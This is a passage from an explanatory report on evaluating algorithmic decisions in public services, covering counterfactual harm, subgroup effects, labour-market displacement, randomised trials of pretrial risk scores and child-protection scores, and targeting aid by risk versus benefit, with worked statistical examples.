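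The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied that averages can miss harm. In their hypothetical example, a drug reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points, yet trial data combined with records of patients' own choices prove that it kills 21% of men, who would have lived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that average effects in the same data also show the problem, because the drug raises deaths by 70 percentage points among men who would not have chosen it. They prove that whenever such data establish that a treatment harms somebody, the data also establish that it does harm on average in at least one of three groups, namely the whole population, people who would choose the treatment, and people who would not.

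Another criticism concerns choices between more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an example with hypothetical figures that ranks six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die (1); five-sixths keep a latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
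| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); half are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); one-sixth are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new option helped at least as many people as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

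The circle arises because this rule counts the people who lose but does not measure how much they lose, and because the baseline changes at each step. The penalty that Richens and colleagues propose measures the size of each loss against one fixed default, so it gives every option a single score and cannot produce a circle. However, the ranking then depends on the default. For a jobseeker, the default could be no course or the course the agency offered last year.

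Most social welfare functions can be calculated without knowing who was harmed. If the members of a group are otherwise alike, a utilitarian sum, maximin and leximin all depend only on how many of them end up in work, which a trial can measure. Among the long-term unemployed, 45 end up in work instead of 20, and these functions give the same result whether or not the 45 include the 20 who would have found work anyway. The number harmed matters to people who think that preventing someone from getting a job is worse than failing to help someone into one. Many people hold this view, which is a familiar reading of the doctor's maxim "first, do no harm".

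Conditional effects seem the better basis for routine decisions because outsiders can check them. A wide range of estimates for the share of people harmed is still a good reason to ask participants what went wrong. If there is direct evidence that a programme injures people, an agency could reasonably accept a somewhat lower average benefit to avoid those injuries.

### Choosing the groups

A conditional effect depends on which features researchers use to form the groups. The five-point loss for mid-career workers might be the average of a 10-point gain for people changing occupation and a 20-point loss for people staying in the same one, if the two groups are the same size. A caseworker who knew this would make better decisions than one who knew only the average.

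Sarvet and Stensrud therefore define a person's relevant features as the largest set of known characteristics for which the decision-maker knows whether the effect is positive or negative. Under this definition, whether a decision counts as harmful depends on the decision-maker's evidence. Sending an occupation-changer on the course would count as harmful while the agency knew only the effect on mid-career workers as a whole, but not once the agency learned the effect on occupation-changers.

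The features must date from before the decision. Comparing only people who finished the course with people who never started it would reintroduce selection bias, because those who drop out may differ from those who stay. It also helps if people cannot easily change the features on paper. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) gives the example of borrowers who improve their credit records by becoming authorised users of somebody else's credit card. This may qualify them for a programme without making them more likely to benefit from it.

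Some groups, such as those defined by race or gender, matter because of a history of discrimination, whether or not membership predicts who benefits. A feature such as distance from the training centre may predict benefit well but not matter in this way.

Dividing people more finely makes each estimate less certain. With 100 mid-career workers on the course and 100 in a comparison group, the margin of error on the effect is about 14 points either way, so a loss of five points would be indistinguishable from no effect. A trial needs about 1,600 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss, and ten times as many to detect it separately in each of ten subgroups.

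Testing many groups also produces false findings. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time. If they test 20 independent groups in which a programme has no effect, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. An agency that tests enough groups is therefore likely to find one in which its course appears to work, even if the course has no effect.

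A large French experiment on job counselling illustrates how often randomly formed groups differ by chance. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, checked for 72 differences between the groups in characteristics that the counselling could not have affected, such as age. Eight were significant at the 10% level, compared with the roughly seven expected by chance alone.

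In the same experiment, counselling some jobseekers appeared to hurt other men but not other women, and the difference came from people with more than two years of higher education. The researchers had not expected this and found no solid explanation. A ministry should test such a finding in a new trial before it writes separate rules for men and women.

Researchers can reduce the risk of false findings by naming a few groups in advance or by demanding stronger evidence when they test many. With 20 tests, a significance threshold of 0.25% for each keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. When an algorithm searches for the groups, researchers can use one part of the data for the search and another to estimate the effects. Kallus rotates the parts, so that everyone's data contribute to the final estimate but the pattern applied to each person is learned only from other people's data.

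### Effects on bystanders

The notation Y(1) and Y(0) implies that a jobseeker's outcome depends only on whether that jobseeker takes the course. Kasy makes this assumption explicitly, for simplicity. It fails when jobs are scarce, because a participant may get a job that somebody else would have had.

Such displacement can make a programme look better than it is. Suppose the course raises employment among its 100 long-term unemployed participants from 20% to 45%, but five of the 25 extra jobs would have gone to members of a comparison group of the same size. Employment in the comparison group then falls from 20% to 15%. A trial would measure an effect of 45 − 15 = 30 percentage points, although the net gain is 25 − 5 = 20 jobs.

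Crépon and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this. It covered young French people with at least two years of higher education who had been looking for work for at least six months. Private agencies offered them intensive counselling, with weekly meetings and help finding vacancies. The government paid the agencies up to €2,100 per person: 25% on enrolment, 40% when the person signed a contract for more than six months, and 35% if they were still employed six months later.

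The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers who would receive the offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each area would receive it. They could therefore compare jobseekers who received no offer in areas where others did with jobseekers in areas where nobody did. Any difference between these groups would be an effect of the programme on people who were not offered it.

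The main results concern 11,806 people who were not in work at the start. After eight months, those who received the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who did not. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But people without an offer in these areas were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas without the programme. An offer therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points compared with areas without the programme, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By 12 months, even the advantage within areas had disappeared.

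Part of the reason is that only 35% of the people who received an offer enrolled, or 43% of those out of work. The others faced stronger competition without any help. Crépon and colleagues estimate that counselling got 36 in every 1,000 participants into long-term jobs within eight months. For every 1,000 participants there were about 2,300 untreated jobseekers in the same areas, and the programme displaced an estimated 48 of them. The point estimate is therefore a net loss of 12 jobs, though the margin of error includes zero. Ignoring displacement would have produced an estimated gain of 57 jobs.

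The losses were largest where work was hardest to find. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, people in the most competitive job markets who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than similar people in areas without it. This fits a model in which the number of jobs grows slowly when people search harder. In more conventional models, firms create enough vacancies to absorb the extra search effort.

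The evidence for displacement is weaker than it may appear from these figures. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level. It also did not clearly increase with the share of people who received an offer, although one would expect it to if they were taking other people's jobs. Crépon and colleagues attribute this to a lack of statistical power, since eligible people made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average. The earlier research they cite is also mixed, with a study of a British programme for young people finding no significant effect on bystanders and a Danish study finding hints of a large one. However, their own data did not cover ineligible jobseekers, so they may have missed some of the displacement.

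The effect of displacement on social welfare depends on who loses the job. In France, the losers the researchers could measure were other young graduates, similar to those who gained. If all 25 extra jobs for the long-term unemployed in the course example instead displaced recent graduates, total employment would not change. But if a graduate's job counts 0.5 to 1 times as much as a long-term unemployed person's, the swap would be worth between 0 and 12.5 jobs for the long-term unemployed. If the 25 jobs displaced people with health problems, whose jobs count at least as much as those of the long-term unemployed, the course would at best leave social welfare unchanged.

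## Measuring what a deployed algorithm does

In the course example so far, the algorithm fills the places itself. In many public bodies, though, an algorithm only produces a score, and a judge, doctor or caseworker decides how to use it. An evaluation then has to establish whether the score changes their decisions and whether those changes do any good.

### From a score to an outcome

Raji and colleagues set out a chain of steps between an algorithm's adoption and its effects on people. The table shows these steps for an employment agency where caseworkers choose who goes on the course.

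| Step | Symbol | In the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption policy | Z | The agency shows caseworkers a score, or does not |
| Score | R | A jobseeker's predicted chance of still being out of work in six months |
| Label | Ŷ | "High risk" for anyone with a score above 60% |
| Decision | D | The caseworker offers a place, or does not |
| Outcome | Y | The jobseeker has a job six months later, or does not |

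Accuracy measures how closely the score, or the label made from it, matches the outcome. It doesn't measure whether caseworkers act on the score or whether their actions help people. Caseworkers might ignore a perfectly accurate score, or they might follow it and send people on a course that doesn't help them.

An algorithm's measured accuracy can fall because the system works. Suppose a college's algorithm flags 100 students, 60 of whom would drop out without help, and advisers persuade half of those 60 to stay. Then 70 of the flagged students will not drop out, and the algorithm will seem to have been wrong about most of them.

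Errors in a score can also change how people respond to it. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was reported to rank a patient with sepsis above a patient without it more than 80% of the time. In a 2021 study at another site, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged too many without it, so staff came to distrust its alerts and may ignore even the correct ones.

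A score can affect a person only by changing what somebody decides about them. The average effect of adopting it is therefore the mean, over everyone, of

(D with the score − D without the score) · (Y(1) − Y(0)).

The first factor is zero for everyone who would receive the same decision either way, and the second is zero for everyone whose outcome does not depend on the decision. If the score leads caseworkers to move ten places from graduates to the long-term unemployed, then on average graduates as a group lose 0.5 jobs and the long-term unemployed gain 2.5. If the caseworkers would have moved those places anyway, the score has no effect on either group's jobs.

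Many studies cover only part of this chain. New York City publishes extensive information about its pretrial risk assessment, but Raji and colleagues point out that it omits how judges' release decisions vary with the score. Other researchers have estimated how pretrial detention affects defendants without knowing whether the judge saw a score. Comparing outcomes before and after adoption covers the whole chain, but if nothing improves, the agency cannot tell whether it needs a better score, a clearer screen for its caseworkers or a better course.

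### When a rule leaves nobody to compare

The fee-maximising algorithm's records lack overlap because no group in them includes both people who took the course and people who did not. Ten more years of such records would not show the course's effect on any group, including the graduates. Kasy notes that this happens whenever an algorithm makes decisions by a fixed rule without randomness.

A small lottery would fix this. Suppose that for four intakes the agency takes ten of its 100 places away from graduates and gives them to long-term unemployed people drawn by lot. It could then compare 40 people from this group who took the course with 360 who did not. On average, 45% of those who took it and 20% of those who did not would find work. The margin of error on this 25-point difference would be about 16 percentage points, which is small enough to establish that the course helps.

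The agency would give up 12 of the 300 fees it could expect over the four intakes, and its participants would gain eight more jobs than under its rule. The same lottery among mid-career workers would result in four fewer jobs, and the five-point harm to them would be too small to detect with so few places. Nobody could know in advance which groups would gain. An agency could limit such losses by starting with a few places and adding more only where early results are promising.

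When a lottery is impossible, researchers can try to extrapolate from groups that overlap to groups that do not. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, a 2021 paper, applies this idea to data from a trial of pretrial risk scores to look for a recommendation rule that improves on the existing one and remains easy to understand. The result depends partly on how similar the groups are, which the data cannot fully show.

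### Trials and their substitutes

An organisation can also randomise whether officials see the algorithm's score in each case. Officials still make every decision, so this is possible even where the law requires a human to decide.

It also requires no access to the algorithm's internals, which matters because public bodies often buy software they cannot inspect. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes colleges that use commercial systems to flag students at risk of dropping out, under contracts that generally forbid the colleges to examine or change the model. Such a college could still show its advisers the flags for a random half of students and compare how many in each half stay enrolled.

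Randomising which cases come with a score can understate the score's effect when the same person decides both kinds of case. A judge who sees scores in some cases may start to look for the same warning signs in the others, which would make the two sets of decisions more alike. Other features of the trial's design, such as how often the score recommends action, may also influence the decision-maker. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data on real bail hearings to simulate how such design choices can change the measured effect on judges' decisions.

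Giving the score to some judges and not to others avoids this carry-over but requires many more cases, because a judge's decisions tend to resemble each other. Suppose 20 judges hear 100 cases each, and differences between judges account for 5% of the variation in outcomes. The 2,000 cases contain about as much information as 336 independent cases.

If an agency introduces a score in one office after another, researchers can compare the change in offices that have it with the change in offices still waiting. If employment rises from 40% to 46% in the first offices and from 42% to 45% in the others, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the score, which is doubtful if the first offices had the most ambitious managers. The assumption is much safer if the agency chooses the order at random.

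Another method compares patients on either side of a cut-off. The hospital algorithm that used costs as a measure of need automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of its score. Patients just above and just below that line are almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in their later health would be evidence of the effect of being put forward. This works if nothing else changes at the line and staff cannot move a favoured patient over it. The result applies only to patients near the line, so a hospital would learn little from it about the effect of lowering the line to the 80th percentile.

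### Estimating welfare under a rule nobody has tried

After a lottery, an agency can also estimate how a different rule would have performed. Kasy gives a method for decisions that an algorithm makes by itself. Let v(Y, X) be the social value of outcome Y for a person with features X, which is where the welfare weights enter, and let d*(X) be the proposed rule. Researchers estimate the average social value among people with features X who received the decision, and the average among similar people who did not. They then combine the two in the proportions that the new rule would produce. For n people, estimated social welfare is

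(1/n) · Σᵢ { Ê[v(Y, X) | D = 1, X = Xᵢ] · d*(Xᵢ) + Ê[v(Y, X) | D = 0, X = Xᵢ] · (1 − d*(Xᵢ)) },

where Ê stands for an estimated average and the sum runs over everyone in the data. Kasy's printed formula has D = 1 in both terms. This must be a misprint, since the proposed rule would then cancel out and every rule would receive the same score.

A proposal might divide the 100 places equally between the long-term unemployed and people with health problems. An agency that had already given places by lottery to some members of every group could evaluate this proposal as follows, ignoring sampling error.

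| Group | In work with the course | In work without it | Share given a place under the new rule | Expected in work (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates | 70 + 5 = 75% | 70% | 0 | 70 |
| Mid-career workers | 45% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Long-term unemployed | 45% | 20% | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| People with health problems | 12% | 10% | 0.5 | 11 |

The proposal would put 163.5 people in work, compared with 175 if the long-term unemployed received every place. Counting each job for a person with health problems as three would raise the totals to 185.5 and 195, which would narrow the gap but still leave the proposal behind.

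The method requires X to include everything that influenced the original decision. This is automatically true when an algorithm decides, but a judge also reads a police officer's account of the arrest and listens to the lawyers, and researchers may have no record of what the judge learned from them. In trials with human decision-makers, researchers therefore compare cases by whether the official was randomly shown the score, not by what the official decided. The method also assumes that giving one person a place does not affect anyone else, so it would miss the displacement that the French counselling experiment was designed to detect.

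### Pretrial risk scores in Dane County

The first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real bail hearings took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, is a points formula based on a person's age and criminal history, and does not use race or sex. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no payment.

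In the county studied in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the numbers in advance, so they could not influence which cases came with a printout.

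Interim data cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year. The table shows the share who received cash bail, based on counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). Differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| What the formula recommended | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
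| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 |

The rows above the bottom one suggest that the score made the judge more lenient with some people and stricter with others, even though the bottom row suggests it made no difference. The margins of error are about four points for the first row and 7.5 for the second, so only the increase in cash bail is clearly more than chance. Even with the score, the judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, usually by being more lenient.

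The final results were similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when the court officer had the score. Yet 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

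The data are not strong enough to support Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that the score "simply had no effect" and caused no harm. The interim cases were about 40% of all those enrolled, which implies a full trial of roughly 4,700. If half of them were in each group, the margin of error on new crime would be about 2.5 percentage points. The results would then be compatible with anything from 1.5 fewer to 3.5 more people committing a new crime per 100 cases.

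Still, there are two good reasons to expect a very small effect. First, the formula did not separate risky cases from safe ones very well, since people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it than people with low scores. Second, bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on low cash bail.

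In the interim data, the score raised the judge's agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. If 5% of the people with changed decisions were deterrable, misconduct would change by 0.056 × 0.05, or about three cases in 1,000, even if every change were in the right direction. Detecting such a small effect reliably would take almost 400,000 cases in each group. On these assumptions, even a much more accurate score would not have helped the county much unless it also changed many more decisions, because the judge's decisions had so little influence on misconduct.

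The 5% is uncertain. Imai and colleagues' interim analysis estimated that 67% of people would return to court whatever the judge decided, and 20% would fail to return whatever the judge decided. It estimated that another 6% would return if given small bail, and 7% only if given larger bail. Such estimates assume that the data include everything that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, but in Dane County the judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job and family, which the data did not include.

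#### Effects by sex and race

In the interim data, women were more likely to receive a signature bond when the judge saw the score (84%, compared with 79% without it), while men were slightly less likely to (72%, compared with 74%). Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men who posed a higher risk. The score appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes and to have little effect on racial differences.

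The sample contained only 400 women, and the margin of error on the five-point difference among them is nearly eight points. The racial comparison included only men for the same reason. Even if the pattern for women is real, it is not clearly an improvement, since the score did not seem to help the judge tell high-risk women from low-risk ones.

#### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A missed risk occurs when someone released on a signature bond commits a new crime, and needless bail occurs when someone who would not have committed one has to pay cash bail. The records show every missed risk but never show needless bail, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

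Ben-Michael and colleagues measured the change in needless bail without observing any instance of it. The county assigned cases more or less at random, so the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same whether or not the judge saw the score. Each of these people receives either a signature bond or needless bail. If the share who get a signature bond and commit no new crime is one percentage point higher when judges see the score, the share who get needless bail must be one point lower.

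In Imai and colleagues' published counts, that share rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points. Missed risks fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two kinds of mistakes fell by just under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for people's characteristics. They also found no significant improvement, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

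They also asked what would happen if the formula replaced the judge. The trial didn't test this, so they calculated the range of answers consistent with the data. The formula would impose needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. When the outcome was new crimes, this difference was statistically significant among non-white and male defendants but not among white and female ones, even though the formula ignores race.

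Whether the formula's harsher decisions are worse depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a missed crime. The judge alone does better than the formula if one case of needless bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one missed crime. At lower values, the data do not show which is better, and at no value between 0.01 and 100 did they show that the formula was better. For violent crime, the threshold in an earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) was only 0.35. It was lower, even though violence is worse than other crime, because violence was much rarer and the formula would have imposed bail on many people to prevent it.

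The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, by asking it to act as a Dane County judge. It was also harsher than the real judge in every group. This is evidence against using that model with a short prompt to make bail decisions, but not against every later system.

These comparisons count all needless bail as the same kind of mistake, but a defendant who pays $200 and goes home loses far less than one who spends two months in jail because they cannot pay. The trial's count of days in jail is a better measure of what defendants have at stake, though it leaves out lost jobs and the effects on their families.

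### Child protection

Two trials in child protection had more encouraging results. In both, officials received a score to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect needed closer attention.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether workers had an algorithm's support when they chose which cases to investigate. Support reduced hospital admissions related to maltreatment, especially among disadvantaged groups, and the agency's surveillance of Black children. Child injuries fell by 29%. Because serious injuries are rare, a few children can change such a percentage considerably, so the exact size of the benefit is less certain than its direction.

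If the result holds up, the algorithm led to fewer injuries among children from disadvantaged groups and fewer investigations of Black families, narrowing gaps without a trade-off between safety and equality. A test of the algorithm's accuracy could not have predicted this, because part of the change came from workers paying better attention to other information in the file that the algorithm had emphasised.

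*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors in the treatment group saw a risk score alongside the usual case records. Showing the score led to more services and foster care placements for children with the highest predicted risk, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes, but this does not show that the disparities stayed the same.

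A fall in referrals is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A referral happens only when somebody reports a concern, and a child in foster care lives with different adults and may see different teachers and neighbours, so referrals could fall even if the child is no safer. Foster care also separates children from their parents, and the county's total referrals do not measure how that affects those families. Suppose the score leads to 10 more placements and prevents 20 later referrals (invented figures). Judging the effect on social welfare would still require knowing how serious the prevented incidents were and how the 10 children fared in care.

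### Dropout warnings in schools

Schools in several countries use algorithms to identify students who may not graduate, so that counsellors can step in early. The evidence is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite one evaluation that found significant improvements in graduation rates at some sites. They also cite a 2023 study of Wisconsin public schools, by Juan Carlos Perdomo, Rediet Abebe and others, that found weak or no effects on student success.

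The Wisconsin study also raises the question of whether schools need a score for each student. According to McConvey and colleagues, models based on information about students' communities predicted as well as models based on individual data, without explicitly using race or gender. If the risk of dropping out depends mainly on where a student goes to school, the money might do more good if spent on extra support for the whole school than on ranking its students.

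A weak effect can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Counsellors may not see the warnings or may lack time to act on them. They may already know who is struggling, so even an accurate warning changes nothing. Or they may act on every warning but have no effective help to offer. Randomly withholding some warnings would show whether they change what counsellors do, but finding out whether counselling works would also require comparing similar students who do and do not receive it.

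Even a large set of past predictions cannot replace such comparisons. McConvey and colleagues analysed 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario and found that international students consistently received the highest predicted chances of success. They give a composite example of a first-semester student who is struggling in his third language but is not on any adviser's list. Researchers can use the records to tell how often a system overlooks students like him, but not whether a meeting with an adviser would have kept him at the college.

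### Why a score helped in some places and not in others

The Dane County score changed decisions, at least modestly, but bail decisions had little influence on whether people offended or returned to court. An investigation or a family support service can plausibly do more to prevent an injury than a bail payment can to prevent a crime. This would explain why scores seem to have helped in child protection, but so could differences in the scores' quality, the officials' training or the information officials already had. None of the trials varied these factors separately.

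So a public body considering a score should first ask what effect the decision has, and on whom. If a better-informed decision would not change the outcome, a better prediction is a waste of money. But where a decision matters a great deal, even a mediocre score could be worth having, as long as it helps officials notice cases they would otherwise overlook.

All these trials miss some effects. Each compared officials who had a score with officials who did not, over a limited period and within the same system, so they could not show long-term or system-wide changes. Judges might rely on a score more after five years of using it, or stop reading it. A county that used one in every case might eventually hire less experienced staff, or base its budget on the number of high-risk labels. The trials also measured harm mainly through official records, such as arrests, hospital admissions and referrals,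 which can miss harms such as the severe fear an investigation may cause a family even when it finds nothing.

The trials also did not compare different goals for the score. In Northampton County, the additional services went to the children with the highest predicted risk. The results suggest that this was better than leaving supervisors without a score, but the children most likely to be harmed are not necessarily those a service can help most. To find out whether a score that predicted how much a service would help each child would have done better, the county would have had to give that score to some supervisors.

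## Choosing whom to help: risk, need or benefit

In Northampton County, the extra services went to the children with the highest predicted risk. The fee-maximising agency gives its places to the jobseekers with the best prospects. An agency could also choose the people whose prospects a place would improve most. These policies rely on different predictions, and each fills the course's 100 places with a different group.

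### Three rules

Let μ₁(X) be the average outcome with the decision among people with features X, and μ₀(X) their average outcome without it. The conditional effect is τ(X) = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X). The agency sets a cut-off t to fill its places.

| Rule | Offer a place if | Group that gets the 100 places | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predicted outcome | μ₁(X) > t | Recent graduates (75% in work with the course) | 5 |
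| Risk targeting | μ₀(X) < t | People with health problems (10% in work without it) | 2 |
| Effect targeting | μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) > t | Long-term unemployed (a gain of 25 points) | 25 |

"Risk" and "need" usually both refer to a prediction of how badly a person will fare without help. Raji and colleagues reverse the inequality in the risk rule because the outcome Y in their examples is something bad, such as dropping out of college.

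Public services often use risk targeting. A 1993 US law requires states to predict which benefit claimants will stay unemployed after their regular benefits run out, and to use the predictions when deciding who gets extra job training (Perdomo 2023, *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*). Many American homelessness services adopted a "vulnerability" score, the VI-SPDAT, after a federal mandate to set priorities formally. According to Raji and colleagues, the score estimates the chance that someone will return to homelessness within two years without extra housing support. It leaves out how much the support would lower that chance.

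### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions, like whether to take an umbrella, need only a forecast. In a 2015 paper, Jon Kleinberg and others gave this example and called such decisions "prediction policy problems".

Risk targeting also works when the effect is unknown but rises with the risk. If a vaccine prevents 90% of cases in every group, it prevents nine cases among 100 people with a 10% risk and 1.8 among 100 people with a 2% risk, so ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit. Suppose that, in each group, the course helped a quarter of the people who would otherwise be out of work to find a job. It would then add 22.5 jobs among people with health problems, 20 among the long-term unemployed, 12.5 among mid-career workers and 7.5 among graduates, so choosing the people at highest risk would add the most jobs.

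Among people who would otherwise be out of work, the actual course adds 25 jobs for the 80 who are long-term unemployed, but only two for the 90 with health problems. Predictions of who will be out of work would be the same in both cases.

### Learning a rule from a trial

An agency with data from a randomised trial can search directly for the rule that would produce the most welfare. Bong builds on two papers that developed this approach. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov (2018) called it empirical welfare maximisation, and Susan Athey and Stefan Wager (2021) extended it to data from outside trials. In its simplest form, the agency chooses the rule d, from a set of rules it is willing to use, that maximises

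(1/n) · Σᵢ d(Xᵢ) · ω(Xᵢ) · [Dᵢ · Yᵢ / p − (1 − Dᵢ) · Yᵢ / (1 − p)],

where p is the chance of a place in the trial and ω(X) is the welfare weight. If p is one half, a participant who finds work counts as +2, a non-participant who finds work counts as −2, and anybody without work counts as 0. Among 100 long-term unemployed people, half of them on the course, an average of 22.5 participants and 10 non-participants would find work. The total is 45 − 20 = 25, the number of jobs the course would add if all 100 took it.

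The method does not require a precise estimate of the effect on each person. To fill 100 places, the agency needs to know that the long-term unemployed gain most, but not whether they gain 15 points or 35.

Which rules the agency is allowed to use matters more. Suppose the law allows it only to set a maximum predicted chance of work and to draw lots among everyone below it. A maximum of 15% admits only people with health problems and adds two jobs. A maximum of 30% also admits the long-term unemployed, and a lottery for 100 places among these 200 people adds 13.5 jobs on average. No rule of this kind would add more jobs, and 13.5 is about half the number the agency could add by choosing the long-term unemployed directly.

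### Reminders to renew student aid

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, ran a trial with 25,167 students at three community colleges who had not renewed by February. Half, chosen at random, received extra texts and emails. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, report that the reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline in June from 37% to 43%. In a second trial in 2018, with 40,638 students, the reminders raised the share from 38% to 50%.

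The researchers then asked which students the university should have reminded in 2017 if it could have reminded only half of them. They predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, and used a causal forest to estimate how much a reminder would change that chance. A causal forest averages thousands of decision trees, each of which divides students into groups so that the reminder's effect differs as much as possible between groups. The researchers tested every selection rule on students whose data had not gone into the predictions.

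| How the university chooses half the students | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Lowest chance of filing without a reminder | Less than a third |
| At random | Half |
| Largest effect estimated by the causal forest | 68% (margin of error 60% to 77%) |
| Largest effect according to a simple formula | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

Choosing the students who seemed to need a reminder most therefore worked worse than choosing at random. Choosing those most likely to file without one worked well, and for large groups it beat the causal forest.

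The simple formula explains why, because it assumes that a reminder raises the log-odds of filing, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount for everyone. If that amount is 0.25, a reminder raises a 50% chance of filing to 56%, but a 5% chance only to 6.3% and a 90% chance to 92%, so people with a middling chance of filing gain most. The formula needs only a prediction of who will file and one estimate of the effect, which leaves less room for error than estimating the effect separately for every type of student.

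This result is not a general case against helping people with poor prospects. A text message is a weak form of help, and Athey and colleagues suggest that it works on students who are already close to filing. A counsellor who filled in the form with students might do more for those who are further from filing. The trial also measured whether students met a non-binding deadline, not how much aid they received. Reminders are cheap and there was no sign that they discouraged anyone, so the university had little reason to leave out half of its students.

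### Cash transfers in Kenya

Cash transfers are a harder case because each one is expensive and charities usually try to reach the poorest. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied a programme in Siaya County run by GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. In villages chosen at random, the charity gave every household with a thatched roof about $1,000 in three payments. This was 75% of an average household's annual spending.

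The analysis covered 4,749 households with thatched roofs, in villages with and without transfers. Interviewers returned between 9 and 31 months after the start date assigned to each village. The researchers used 16 characteristics recorded beforehand, such as household size and major assets, to predict how each household would fare without the money and how much difference the money would make. They compared the half with the lowest predicted consumption per person to the half with the largest predicted gains. Some households were in both halves.

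Without a transfer, the most deprived half consumed 31% less per person than average, and the half with the largest gains consumed 25% more than average. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the half with the largest gains than in the most deprived half. Income and assets showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Household size was by far the best predictor of both need and benefit. Larger households were better off per person and gained more in total. They may have been able to spare a member for a risky but profitable venture.

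Welfare weights can settle the choice between need and benefit. For small gains, an agency can rank people by ω(X) · τ(X), their weight times the effect on them. Equal weights turn this into effect targeting. Equal effects turn it into risk targeting, provided that worse-off people have higher weights. For large gains, the weight changes as the person becomes better off, so the agency should instead rank people by

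v(μ₀(X) + τ(X)) − v(μ₀(X)),

where v is a concave function of welfare. In the next table, which uses invented figures, a transfer raises one household's income from €5,000 to €6,000 and another's from €10,000 to €12,500.

| Function v | Gain for the poorer household | Gain for the richer household | Who gets the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000 | 2,500 | Richer |
| Logarithm of income | 0.18 | 0.22 | Richer |
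| −100,000 / income | 3.3 | 2.0 | Poorer |

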